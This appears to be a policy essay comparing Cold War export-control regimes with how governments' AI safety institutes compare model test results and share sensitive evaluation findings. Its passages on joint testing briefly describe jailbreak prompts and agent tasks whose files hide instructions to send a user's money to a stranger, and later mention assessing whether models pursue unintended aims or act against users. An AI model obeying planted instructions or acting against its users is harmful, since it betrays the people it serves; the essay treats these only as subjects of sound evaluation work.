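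The failure to get the grinders onto CoCom's list mattered more than any carelessness in licensing. GAO found that the reviewing officials knew the machines would probably ease a Soviet shortage of bearings for military use. Without a CoCom listing, Washington was left to refuse the sale alone while the Soviet Union could turn to Switzerland. The technician's visit showed whether the machines were equivalent, but it remained unknown whether diplomats could have removed the Swiss alternative.

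### Know-how instead of products

In 1976 a Pentagon advisory panel argued that the whole export control system focused on the wrong things. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, is usually called the Bucy Report, after the panel's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of the electronics company Texas Instruments. The panel studied airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and solid-state electronics, and concluded that governments should give controlling design and manufacturing knowledge priority over controlling products.

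It began by arguing that someone who buys a product can use it but will rarely discover how to make it by taking it apart, whereas someone who learns the manufacturing process can make any number of them and improve the design. A supplier can also stop delivering machines or spare parts, but it cannot take back knowledge it has already shared.

The panel ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how much know-how they conveyed. Complete factories, joint ventures and licences with extensive teaching came near the top, while ordinary product sales and trade exhibitions ranked near the bottom. The panel conceded that the ranking was somewhat arbitrary, though specialists in the four industries had reached very similar results.

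It also thought officials were wasting their attention. The American export office received more than 200 licence applications a day, 20 to 25 of them for Communist countries, and gave routine product sales as much scrutiny as transfers of manufacturing skill. The panel wanted to shorten CoCom's list drastically and concentrate on three categories:

- detailed design and manufacturing instructions;
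- "keystone" equipment, meaning the one specialized machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line;
- products that come with extensive instruction in operating, applying or maintaining them.

It had little faith in promises about how a buyer would use a product. The seller was usually responsible for reporting violations, and a seller that reported a customer risked losing that customer's business.

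A later case supports the point about irreversibility. In 1978 the United States licensed a firm to give the Soviet Union technical data on protective coatings for metal. Defense officials had at first opposed the licences because the same methods were also used for military jet engines. In 1980 the government suspended and then revoked the licences, based on much the same information it had used to approve them. By then, GAO found, the firm had handed over all the data, but most of the related production equipment had not yet left the United States.

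Britain had taken a similar position before the panel met. In January 1969, officials in London told the State Department that they could accept tighter restrictions on component technology and production equipment for computers, but not on finished machines. But CoCom members did not agree easily. Several governments said they had no legal power to control know-how, as opposed to equipment, and many European officials doubted that anyone could separate a technology from the product it was used to make.

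In 1979 the US Congress wrote the panel's recommendations into the Export Administration Act. The Defense Department began a Militarily Critical Technologies List, covering 15 broad areas such as computer networking, software, sensors and advanced optics. The panel had wanted fewer controls on products in exchange for stricter ones on know-how. Lind and Mastanduno argue that its approach instead expanded American controls and led Washington to seek broader ones in CoCom.

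One explanation for the expansion of controls is that technical knowledge can't be neatly divided into civilian and military. Officials can sometimes tell whether a product's buyer is military or civilian, but the knowledge needed to design a circuit or write reliable software supports both kinds of work. The panel worried that even commercial computers would give Soviet managers and programmers useful experience of running large systems. By that reasoning, almost any business computer could be dangerous.

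The idea of controlling know-how gained ground in Paris, where CoCom's members widened the embargo on computer designs and blueprints in 1984. The other governments were expected to write new regulations to enforce it. But GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) reported that the American list rarely informed export control decisions. FreightWaves' *GAO*, a news summary of that report, quotes the auditors as saying that officials found the list "too broad, difficult to use, and out of date". A later GAO report found that the Defense Department had stopped updating it. The case for controlling know-how was sound, but officials never found a way to describe it as precisely as they had described machines.

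### A common list without a common decision

The Wassenaar Arrangement kept CoCom's method of defining items but dropped its collective decisions about sales. Its control list includes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print the finest circuits, but as Lind and Mastanduno note, members are not obliged to withhold them from any particular country. A member that objects to a sale can only try to persuade the exporting government and tell other members about sales it has itself refused.

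The change from CoCom to Wassenaar was less abrupt than it looks, because CoCom already let governments license some listed goods at their own discretion. *Elements of a New Response* objected that this amounted to unilateral control, and recommended a list short enough for all members to review every case. French officials had proposed general guidelines in 1979, with no discussion of individual sales, because they wanted to judge for themselves how to protect France. Wassenaar is much closer to the French proposal.

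National discretion also made a wider membership possible. Western governments would hardly have given Russia a veto over their individual exports, although it does have a say in what goes on the list. But national discretion also means that members who agree on what to control no longer have to agree on which exports to allow. Firms in two member countries may both need a licence for the same machine, but only one may get it.

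### What depended on measurement

Some of CoCom's methods would have worked even if the controlled items could not be measured. Whatever they were controlling, governments could have set review dates, exchanged proposals, required unanimity and given one another 18 days to object to a sale. Decisions on exceptions already relied on judgement about the buyer and the intended use.

Exporters and customs officers in 15 countries could apply the same licensing rule to computers because each machine had a rating and the list set a threshold. The ratings also let members reserve the unanimous vote for the fastest machines and give slower ones a lighter review. Governments that disagreed about how dangerous computers were could still agree on a threshold between their positions. In the Bryant case, a technician could compare American and Swiss grinders because he had both in front of him, doing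 the same job.

Some disagreement remained even when controls were based on measurements. Lewis reports that members interpreted some technical parameters differently, and the array processors got past the controls even though reviewers had checked the figures. Controls on know-how had an even weaker basis. Officials often defined a restricted technology by the equipment it related to, as the White House did for computers in 1974, so these controls also relied on descriptions of physical products.

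CoCom used a computer's processing data rate, which officials in Tokyo and Bonn could calculate from the same design specifications. A capability threshold for an AI model is not tied to a physical product in this way, and a model's score depends partly on how testers run the test. Governments would have to agree on how to produce the score before they could use it as CoCom used the data rate.

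## How governments compare AI test results

An AI model's score depends on the wording of the task, the tools the testers supply, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the grader, which may be a person or another AI model. Governments that wanted a common threshold would have to standardize these conditions, or at least know how much each one affects the score. The Network has worked on that problem since it began, and has made more progress on it than on deciding what a given score should lead to.

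### Two institutes, one model

Suppose two governments agree to restrict any model that can solve at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and that one model always solves 30 of the tasks, never solves another 30, and solves each of the other 40 on one attempt in four.

Institute A gives the model one attempt at each task. The model's expected score is 30 + (40 × 0.25) = 40, which is below the threshold. Institute B allows five attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds. The model has a 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent, chance of failing all five attempts at any one of the 40 uncertain tasks, so it should solve about 76 per cent of them. Its expected score at Institute B is therefore 60.5, which is above the threshold, and Institute B's government would restrict it.

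| Attempts allowed per task | Expected score if one success is enough | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | No |
| 2 | 47.5 | No |
| 3 | 53.1 | Yes |
| 5 | 60.5 | Yes |
| 10 | 67.7 | Yes |

The institutes get different scores because they combine the attempts differently. Chance would usually move Institute A's score by no more than five or six points, which is too little to explain the gap. Repeating the test would not remove the gap either, because if Institute A ran every task ten times and reported the average, it would still get about 40.

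Which score is more useful depends on the attacker. Someone trying to break into a stolen file can let the model try repeatedly and needs only one success, whereas an intruder in a guarded network may set off an alarm with the first failure. An agreement on "50 tasks" therefore means little unless the governments also agree on which attacker they are considering.

Real models, like the invented one, can succeed at an exercise on one attempt and fail on another. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which two models attempted each of 79 hacking exercises ten times. One model had mixed results on 45 exercises, and the other on 39.

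The computing budget has a similar effect. Testers usually set it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the model has to stop when it reaches the limit. UK AISI found that models solved around 8 per cent of its narrower cyber tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and that some tasks took up to 50 million. A tester with a budget below 10 million tokens would have recorded all of those as failures. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two simulated targets, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that takes seven. Performance rose with the computing budget and showed no sign of levelling off.

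Testers can make models comparable by giving each the same token budget, as UK AISI did with a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it tracked how quickly cyber abilities were improving. But the results only show what an attacker could do with that budget, and a well-funded attacker can buy more tokens.

### The pilot of November 2024

The Network ran its first joint exercise shortly before its founding meeting in San Francisco. Between October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They ran the tests on two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, and their technical staff met weekly.

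The institutes chose easy public tests on purpose, because they wanted to learn about the process. One consisted of school mathematics problems, and another tested reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions mixed in. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
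|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Mathematics, after corrections | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The gap in mathematics arose because the institutes had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and their software extracted its final answers in different ways. The institutes found this by exchanging code and reading one another's output logs, and Singapore's score then rose by more than six points.

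The reading scores differed because the institutes had deliberately written different instructions. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompts, while the other two gave basic instructions. The same model would have scored above a threshold of 80 in Washington and below it in London and Singapore. The British and American teams reported margins of error of less than half a point, which covered very little of the real uncertainty.

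In the pilot, three competent teams found and fixed the technical faults within weeks, which is encouraging. But they could do so because the model and the tests were public and nobody objected to sharing the logs. If the model had been unreleased and the hacking tasks secret, the teams might have had only the conflicting scores.

### Ten languages and an unreliable grader

The American institute had also tested the pilot model in fourteen languages and found that it did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. In their second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, Network members examined whether safeguards also work less well in languages other than English.

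*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. The prompts covered five categories of harm: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). An AI grader and human reviewers each judged whether the responses were acceptable. On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's, but the paper does not identify which model had which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

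The AI grader's errors matter more for a common threshold. Its grades differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese responses, 15.0 per cent of Telugu and 10.6 per cent of Mandarin. The two models' averages were only 11.4 points apart, so a grader that erred mostly in one direction could reverse their ranking in some languages. The grader erred most often on responses that opened with a warning but still gave the harmful help, because it tended to treat the warning as sufficient.

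Human reviewers were also an imperfect standard, and some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The Canadian team, which reviewed the Cantonese responses, found that the right answer could depend on a country's laws. One prompt meant to test for copyright violations involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Governments should find it easier to agree on what counts as a successful cyberattack, since a model either gets into the test system or does not.

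The exercise also had a cybersecurity strand, led by Britain. The members agreed on prompts and software beforehand, so they had much less to reconcile afterward than they did after the pilot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating either strand's results as a sign that any system is unsafe or fit for release.

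### Testing agents

The Network published its third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025 to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver. An AI agent is a model that plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or command line. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the exercise's cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

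Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. Others were innocent requests that contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. The two models had average pass rates of about 46 and 23 per cent, far below those in the earlier exercise on conversation.

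These rates combine dangerous behaviour with incompetence, because an agent could fail by doing harm, by refusing a harmless request or by misusing its tools. About 30 per cent of the harmless English tasks ended in a breakdown of some kind. A government could not tell from the pass rate alone how often an agent would help a fraudster.

AI graders did worse with agents than they had with conversations in the February exercise, though the comparison is rough because the models, tasks and languages had changed. One grader disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. When they disagreed, both graders were usually too lenient. For example, when an agent started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the reviewers failed it, but some graders passed it because the agent had not finished the task.

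In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU tested two open models on two sets of hacking exercises, Intercode and the harder Cybench. They changed one condition at a time to see what affected the scores. The choice of exercises had the largest effect. In one set of runs, a model solved about 57 per cent of Intercode tasks and 8 per cent of Cybench tasks, so governments would need to agree on which tasks to use before setting a threshold such as "half the tasks".

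Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected one model but had little effect on the other. Changing the prompts or removing a single tool had no statistically clear effect. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* cautions that this may not hold for more capable models. UK AISI's later work with larger budgets supports that caution. If the members had written a 2.5-million-token limit into a common standard in 2025, they would now be underrating the strongest models.

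Faults in the test environment caused some of the failures. Seah and colleagues found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions named a file that did not exist. Institutes that wanted to rely on one another's scores would therefore need to inspect the test environment as well as the results.

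All three exercises studied methods, and none set out to decide whether a model was dangerous. People could already use the models tested. The list of participants in the third exercise does not include the United States, although the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench. The Network does not appear to have run a fourth exercise, and its members moved on to writing guidance.

### What the members agreed in 2026

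In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points of agreement from a meeting in San Diego two months earlier:

- Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they run it.
- They should report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should test either best-case or everyday performance, depending on the purpose.
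- They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts.
- They should describe each evaluation separately.
- They should explain the main findings in terms that non-specialists can follow.
- They should estimate uncertainty and make test conditions realistic.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

This is sound advice, and few institutes, if any, would object to it. Even so, NIST (2026) gave a more guarded account a day later, calling the consensus "preliminary" and saying that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in the Network.

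The members also listed five questions they had not settled, including what evaluators should prioritize when money and time are short, how flexible a standard report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. Another was what information evaluators should share, because a full account of a method can help somebody reproduce a dangerous ability.

The institutes had agreed on how to run a test carefully. The remaining question was whether evaluations should use a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. A capability threshold needs a risk model to connect a score to a reason for restricting something, but some evaluations, such as a comparison of models on a public test, do not.

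In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), Canada's institute suggested giving different readers different levels of detail. The public would get enough to understand a result, and developers would get the details they need to fix a weakness. Trusted governments and evaluation networks could receive more sensitive material under controls. The proposal is a sensible starting point, but it does not require anyone to share information.

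The Canadian post also illustrates a statistical problem with any threshold. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89. If the threshold were 80, this result would not be enough to tell with confidence which side the model was on. Separating a true score of 83 from a threshold of 80 would take roughly 600 questions. Difficult hacking tasks take a lot of work to write, and Cybench has only 40.

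In July 2026 the Network (now abbreviated NAAIMES) published more detailed guidance on automated tests. *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to record the number of attempts, how they combined the results, how much reasoning they allowed the model and whether its safeguards were on. They should also check AI graders against human judgement on a sample of responses. To avoid tuning a model to the test, they should typically set aside 20 to 30 per cent of the questions and use them only for the final score.

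If Institutes A and B had followed this guidance, each could have seen immediately why the other's score was different. They would still have had to choose between the scores, and the guidance does not cover how to interpret results.

The guidance also shows that comparable scores and thorough testing can conflict. It says that evaluators comparing models should always grade the outputs in the same way, but it lets them vary the prompts and settings when testing what a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability. This is scientifically sound, but it makes the scores harder to use for a control list. If every institute uses identical prompts, all of them may miss the same ability, but if each does its best to draw the ability out, the most skilled team will report the highest score, as the Americans did in the pilot. CoCom's officials did not have this problem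 with computers, because a computer's rated speed did not depend on the tester's skill.

### Thresholds for cyberattack

Even if governments tested AI models in the same way, they would still have to decide how much ability is too much. Cyberattack is a good risk for comparing existing thresholds because most leading developers and the EU address it. The comparison below uses the policies in force in mid-2025, when the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, though developers revise their policies often.

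Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reached the "high" level if it removed existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model reached one of Google DeepMind's thresholds if it cut the money or other resources needed for high-impact attacks to a tenth or less. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks and had instead committed to investigating the risk.

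The companies were clearly worried about similar things, so a common threshold existed in outline. But a model could cross one company's line without crossing another's. For example, a model that wrote convincing phishing messages and sorted stolen data might cut an experienced gang's costs by a factor of ten but be unable to carry out an attack by itself. None of the three descriptions included a test score, so each company judged for itself whether its results met its description.

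The EU's code named cyber offence as a risk that developers must assess, but it did not set a common threshold either. It let each developer define its own levels of risk. The code was stricter about the quality of testing. NAAIMES notes that it requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, which roughly means that the result is sound and applies outside the test.

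European law has one threshold that works like a parameter on an export control list. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can calculate that figure much as an exporter could calculate a processing data rate. Like the data rate, it measures only computation, so officials still have to guess how dangerous the technology is.

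The United States has concentrated on tests of hacking ability. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing the most advanced American models, before their release, for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may decline to take part, so although the tests can give officials useful warning, they do not give allies a threshold to rely on.

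### Measurement before restrictions

The Network's choice to begin with measurement has several advantages. Governments with very different laws can take part. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that countries which regulate AI in different ways increasingly agree that current evaluations fall short. Members also give up little by sharing better methods, which is mostly a coordination problem. And a restriction based on unreliable scores would probably not last, because the first developer it hurt would commission another test, get a lower score and ask its government to object.

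An AI coalition that adopted a bad threshold under a unanimity rule like CoCom's could also struggle to remove it, even as the models changed every few months.

Critics can reply that measurement will never be finished, so governments that wait for it can postpone the hard decision indefinitely. The history of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes gives this objection some support. At its November 2024 meeting, the Network said that its shared work on assessing risk might include joint risk assessments. Before the meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged members to seek consensus on safety practices, particularly developers' safety frameworks, which contain the thresholds. The Network has since narrowed its stated purpose to measurement and evaluation, which the UK government presented as a response to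 long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

CoCom worked in the opposite order, since its members had already decided to withhold strategic goods when they chose a crude rating for computers. They therefore knew how they would use the rating. This precedent suggests that better measurement will not produce a decision by itself. More work on prompts and graders could bring two institutes' scores closer together without settling how either government should respond to them. The precedent does not show, however, that the AI institutes, which have no shared adversary, should have started with restrictions.

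The AI Security Institute reports that Network members will next work on guidance for testing agents. It also says the French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. The Network could follow that advice itself. For cyberattack tests, members could agree on a set of tasks, a budget, a number of attempts, and a score at which they would have to consult one another. They would not have to promise to restrict a model, and they would learn fairly quickly whether their disagreement was about measurement.

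## Sharing sensitive information among members

Governments could agree to consult one another whenever an AI model reached a certain score, but the agreement would only work if they reported the scores. Members of the export control regimes have long had a similar duty to report. A member that refuses an export is supposed to send the others a denial notification saying what the export was and who the buyer was.

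### One refused sale

In a hypothetical Australia Group case, a trading company asks a Canadian manufacturer for a glass-lined reactor vessel, which resists corrosion and can be used to make pesticides or nerve agents. Canadian officials suspect the company is buying for a weapons programme, so they refuse the licence and notify the Group's chair, who circulates the refusal to the other members.

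The company then approaches a German manufacturer. German officials check the application against past notifications and find the Canadian refusal. Under the no-undercut rule, they must consult Canada before approving a similar export. Canada can explain its suspicions in private, perhaps with intelligence it left out of the notification. Germany can still approve the sale, whereas in CoCom a Canadian objection would have blocked it.

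The nuclear and missile regimes have the same rule, but the Wassenaar Arrangement does not. A Wassenaar member can approve a sale that another member has refused and need only tell the others afterwards, when it is probably too late for them to dissuade it.

Governments can share this kind of information fairly safely because a notification describes a buyer and a product. If a notification leaked, the buyer might learn that officials were watching, but nobody would learn how to build a reactor vessel.

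### Late and missing notifications

GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002) examined how well members of the four regimes kept one another informed. GAO counted 951 denial notifications, of which three countries sent 66 per cent. The share of members that had never reported a denial ranged from 45 per cent in one regime to 65 per cent in another.

Some of those members may have received few applications or refused none. But several governments, including those of Australia, France and Japan, informally discouraged firms from applying for licences that would probably be refused. When a firm followed this advice, its government had no refusal to report, and the buyer could try a supplier in another country without the government there knowing about the earlier attempt.

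The United States had sent a large share of all notifications, but it had failed to tell the Australia Group about 27 sales it had refused since 1996, to destinations that included China, India and Syria. Fifteen involved chemicals that could be used to make toxic agents. The State Department argued that it did not have to report the refusals because the government had made them for reasons unrelated to chemical or biological weapons. The Group's secretariat disagreed. The department's documents showed that officials had reviewed 13 of the 27 for chemical or biological weapons concerns, and the department could not explain why it had not reported them.

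Only Wassenaar set deadlines for reporting refused exports. Members had 60 days to report a refusal involving the more sensitive dual-use items. They reported refusals of the other items, which made up over three-quarters of the dual-use list, in batches every six months. From 1997 to 2001 they met these deadlines about 36 per cent of the time, though Wassenaar's secretariat objected that its database was still incomplete, so the true figure may be somewhat different. Even a report made on time could come too late. The chair of one regime told GAO that a month's delay gave a buyer more than enough time to find another supplier.

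Part of the delay was clerical. The Nuclear Suppliers Group circulated notifications electronically in two days on average, while the missile regime sent them on paper once a month. When GAO asked the State Department for records, officials took minutes to find the records of the two regimes with electronic systems. They took six months to produce the others, which were in drawers of paper files.

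Members also could not reliably check whether others were following the no-undercut rule. The three regimes that had the rule did not collect information on approved exports, so Canada might never have learned that Germany had licensed the reactor vessel. In May 2002 the United States proposed that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group report their approvals, but other members worried about revealing their firms' commercial information. Wassenaar did collect information on approvals for its more sensitive items, but only as totals too broad to identify a buyer.

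The State Department replied that GAO had found no shortcomings that mattered for nonproliferation. GAO measured reporting, so its figures don't show how many buyers exploited the gaps. But they do show that a lack of reports from a government is hard to interpret, and the same would be true of AI testing. An institute that reported no dangerous results might have found none, tested nothing, or promised a developer not to disclose its results.

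### Russia's access to the exchanges

Some members may also have withheld information because they did not trust every recipient. Casey notes that Wassenaar includes states with conflicting security and foreign policy goals, and critics have accused Russia of using the exchanges to gather intelligence. The notifications would be useful for that, since they show which buyers a government is watching and may give clues about how it identified them.

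Outsiders can't easily test the charge because the exchanges are confidential, and GAO's evidence on it is ambiguous. Nonproliferation experts told GAO that Russia had obstructed proposals to put more information into denial notifications, which is odd if Russia wanted to collect more of it. But fuller notifications would also have required Russia to reveal more about its own exports.

Even an unfounded suspicion can do damage, because members are likely to write vaguer notifications if they think a rival will read them. Some officials told GAO that it was still better to have Russia inside the regimes, where others could influence its export controls. That is a reasonable argument for negotiating a control list with Russia, but it gives little reason to send Russia sensitive information. A coalition could negotiate its control list among a large membership and share sensitive information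 within a smaller group.

### What an evaluation can give away

A denial notification reveals little about the technology it concerns, but a full report on a dangerous-capability evaluation might explain how to repeat the dangerous act. Evaluators can disclose much less than a full report, and partners need different amounts of detail for different decisions. The table is ordered roughly from the least harmful leak to the most harmful.

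| What the evaluator discloses | What a leak could do | What a partner could decide with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Hurt the developer's sales; tell attackers which model to try | Whether to ask for more, or to alert its own agencies |
| Score and test conditions | Show competitors how far the developer has got | Whether the model crosses the partner's own threshold |
| Tasks | Let developers train models to pass the test; in biology, spread hazardous material | Whether the test was sound, and how other models perform on it |
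| Method that drew out the ability | Help attackers get more out of this model and similar ones | Whether to trust a low score |
| A way past the safeguards | Let anyone with access misuse the model until the developer fixes it | Whether the safeguards are good enough for release |
| The model itself | Let the holder run and alter it indefinitely | Whether the partner's own testers get the same results |

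The order is approximate. A trick for defeating safeguards becomes much less useful once the developer has blocked it, but a test question about making a pathogen can remain dangerous for decades. Partners should rarely need a copy of the model, because their testers can usually use it on the developer's servers.

A cybersecurity agency that wants to warn hospitals needs to know that a model can attack networks like theirs, but it does not need the evaluation tasks. A government considering a restriction would want the score, the test conditions and at least some of the tasks, because the developer will probably dispute the decision.

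A bare pass or fail is easy to share but useful only if the partners have already agreed on the test. Institutes A and B allowed the same model different numbers of attempts, so they would have sent each other opposite verdicts without the information needed to explain the difference.

### Rules that got in the way of defenders

A cyber evaluation can also find a real flaw in software that people are using. The software's maker, often in another country, needs to hear about it quickly. In 2013 Wassenaar's members made this kind of sharing legally risky, apparently without meaning to.

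In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added an entry on "intrusion software" to their control list. Western companies had been selling spyware to repressive governments, and the members wanted to require licences for those sales. They defined intrusion software as software designed to evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, in order to extract or change data or to make a program carry out outside instructions. The entry covered the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

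Security researchers do something technically very similar. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a short program to prove that an attacker could exploit it, and sends the program to the software's maker with an explanation of how it works. If the maker was abroad, the explanation might now need an export licence. A multinational company responding to a break-in could have the same problem when its engineers in different countries shared their findings. In 2015 the legal complications led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them.

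The US Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the new controls in May 2015 and received hundreds of comments, many of them hostile. The American government then sought to renegotiate the entry with the other Wassenaar members. In December 2017 the members agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", which broadly mean sharing information with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack.

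The original entry described what the software did, much as CoCom's entries described what a computer could do. But attackers and defenders use nearly the same code, so the members had to add exemptions based on the purpose of the exchange and who received the information. These exemptions took four years to add. They are harder to enforce, because a spyware seller can claim to be doing research, but they allowed defenders to work.

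American controls may now be causing a similar problem for tests of whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, trace the problem to the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled information to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. A tester who gets a model to explain how to produce ricin may therefore need a licence before showing the answer to a foreign colleague, and many of the leading biosecurity experts are not American.

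How much export controls restrict sharing depends on which regulations apply. The Commerce Department's rules on dual-use technology require no licence for sharing certain biological information with nationals of Australia Group countries, so many British, Canadian and European experts could receive it without one. The State Department's rules on military technology are much stricter. Their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover controlled information about biological agents, so even an informal conversation with a British colleague about how a model could help someone weaponize anthrax might need approval.

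Approval under either set of rules can take a month or more, while competing developers try to finish their tests in weeks. Both departments can issue authorizations that last several years, which would help a developer that knows in advance whom it wants to work with. Neither set of rules covers information that is already available to the public, so a confidential report for one vetted foreign expert can need a licence even though a published paper does not.

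Bloomfield and colleagues want both departments to issue guidance and create narrow exemptions for approved organizations that screen staff, keep records and undergo audits. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in lighter regulation, complained to the White House in October 2025 about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorization. Bloomfield and colleagues establish a plausible legal risk but do not identify a test that the rules prevented. They also acknowledge that export controls can encourage testing, because a developer might be responsible for an illegal export if its public model gives controlled information to foreign users.

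On balance, the case for an exemption is good. The military rules can keep out experts from the United States' closest allies, and the US government could change those rules without the agreement of 41 other governments, which it needed for intrusion software.

### Britain, Canada and the Five Eyes

Two governments that trust each other can share sensitive information without a regime. On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 AI partnership. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will regularly exchange information on frontier model capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and work on common security standards.

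For "sensitive reporting", the two governments plan to use channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The five governments already have staff with security clearances, protected networks and rules about who may pass a document on. The AI institutes would need years to build these themselves. Members of such a small group can also write more candidly than Wassenaar's members, who have to assume that Russia will read what they send.

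But France, Japan, South Korea and the other Network members outside the Five Eyes would not see the reports. Secrecy can also keep a warning from people who need it, such as hospital managers without clearances, and it makes a restriction harder to justify in public.

The announcement does not commit either government to disclose any particular finding. Britain may also have fewer results to share because the United States asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI.

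### What embedded assessors may publish

Developers have started letting outside evaluators work inside their companies and see material that the public can't. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". Anthropic said it doesn't publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions.

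A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The published terms for three of these arrangements differ in important ways.

| Assessor and developer | Access | What the developer can keep out of the report | What the assessor may still say |
|---|---|---|---|
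| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on the missing material |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | What access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

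Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report, so at least one body besides the company's management will see what the public does not.

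Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but argued that they fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. The right soon proved useful. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which meant Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models could act against users. Readers of Apollo's eventual reports will know not to treat an inconclusive finding as reassurance.

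These are agreements between companies and private evaluators. Unless an allied government makes a separate arrangement, it will see the same redacted report as everyone else.

### When the missing evidence matters

METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how much a reader of the public version can miss. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used the internal version to assess the danger that models would pursue aims Anthropic did not intend. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

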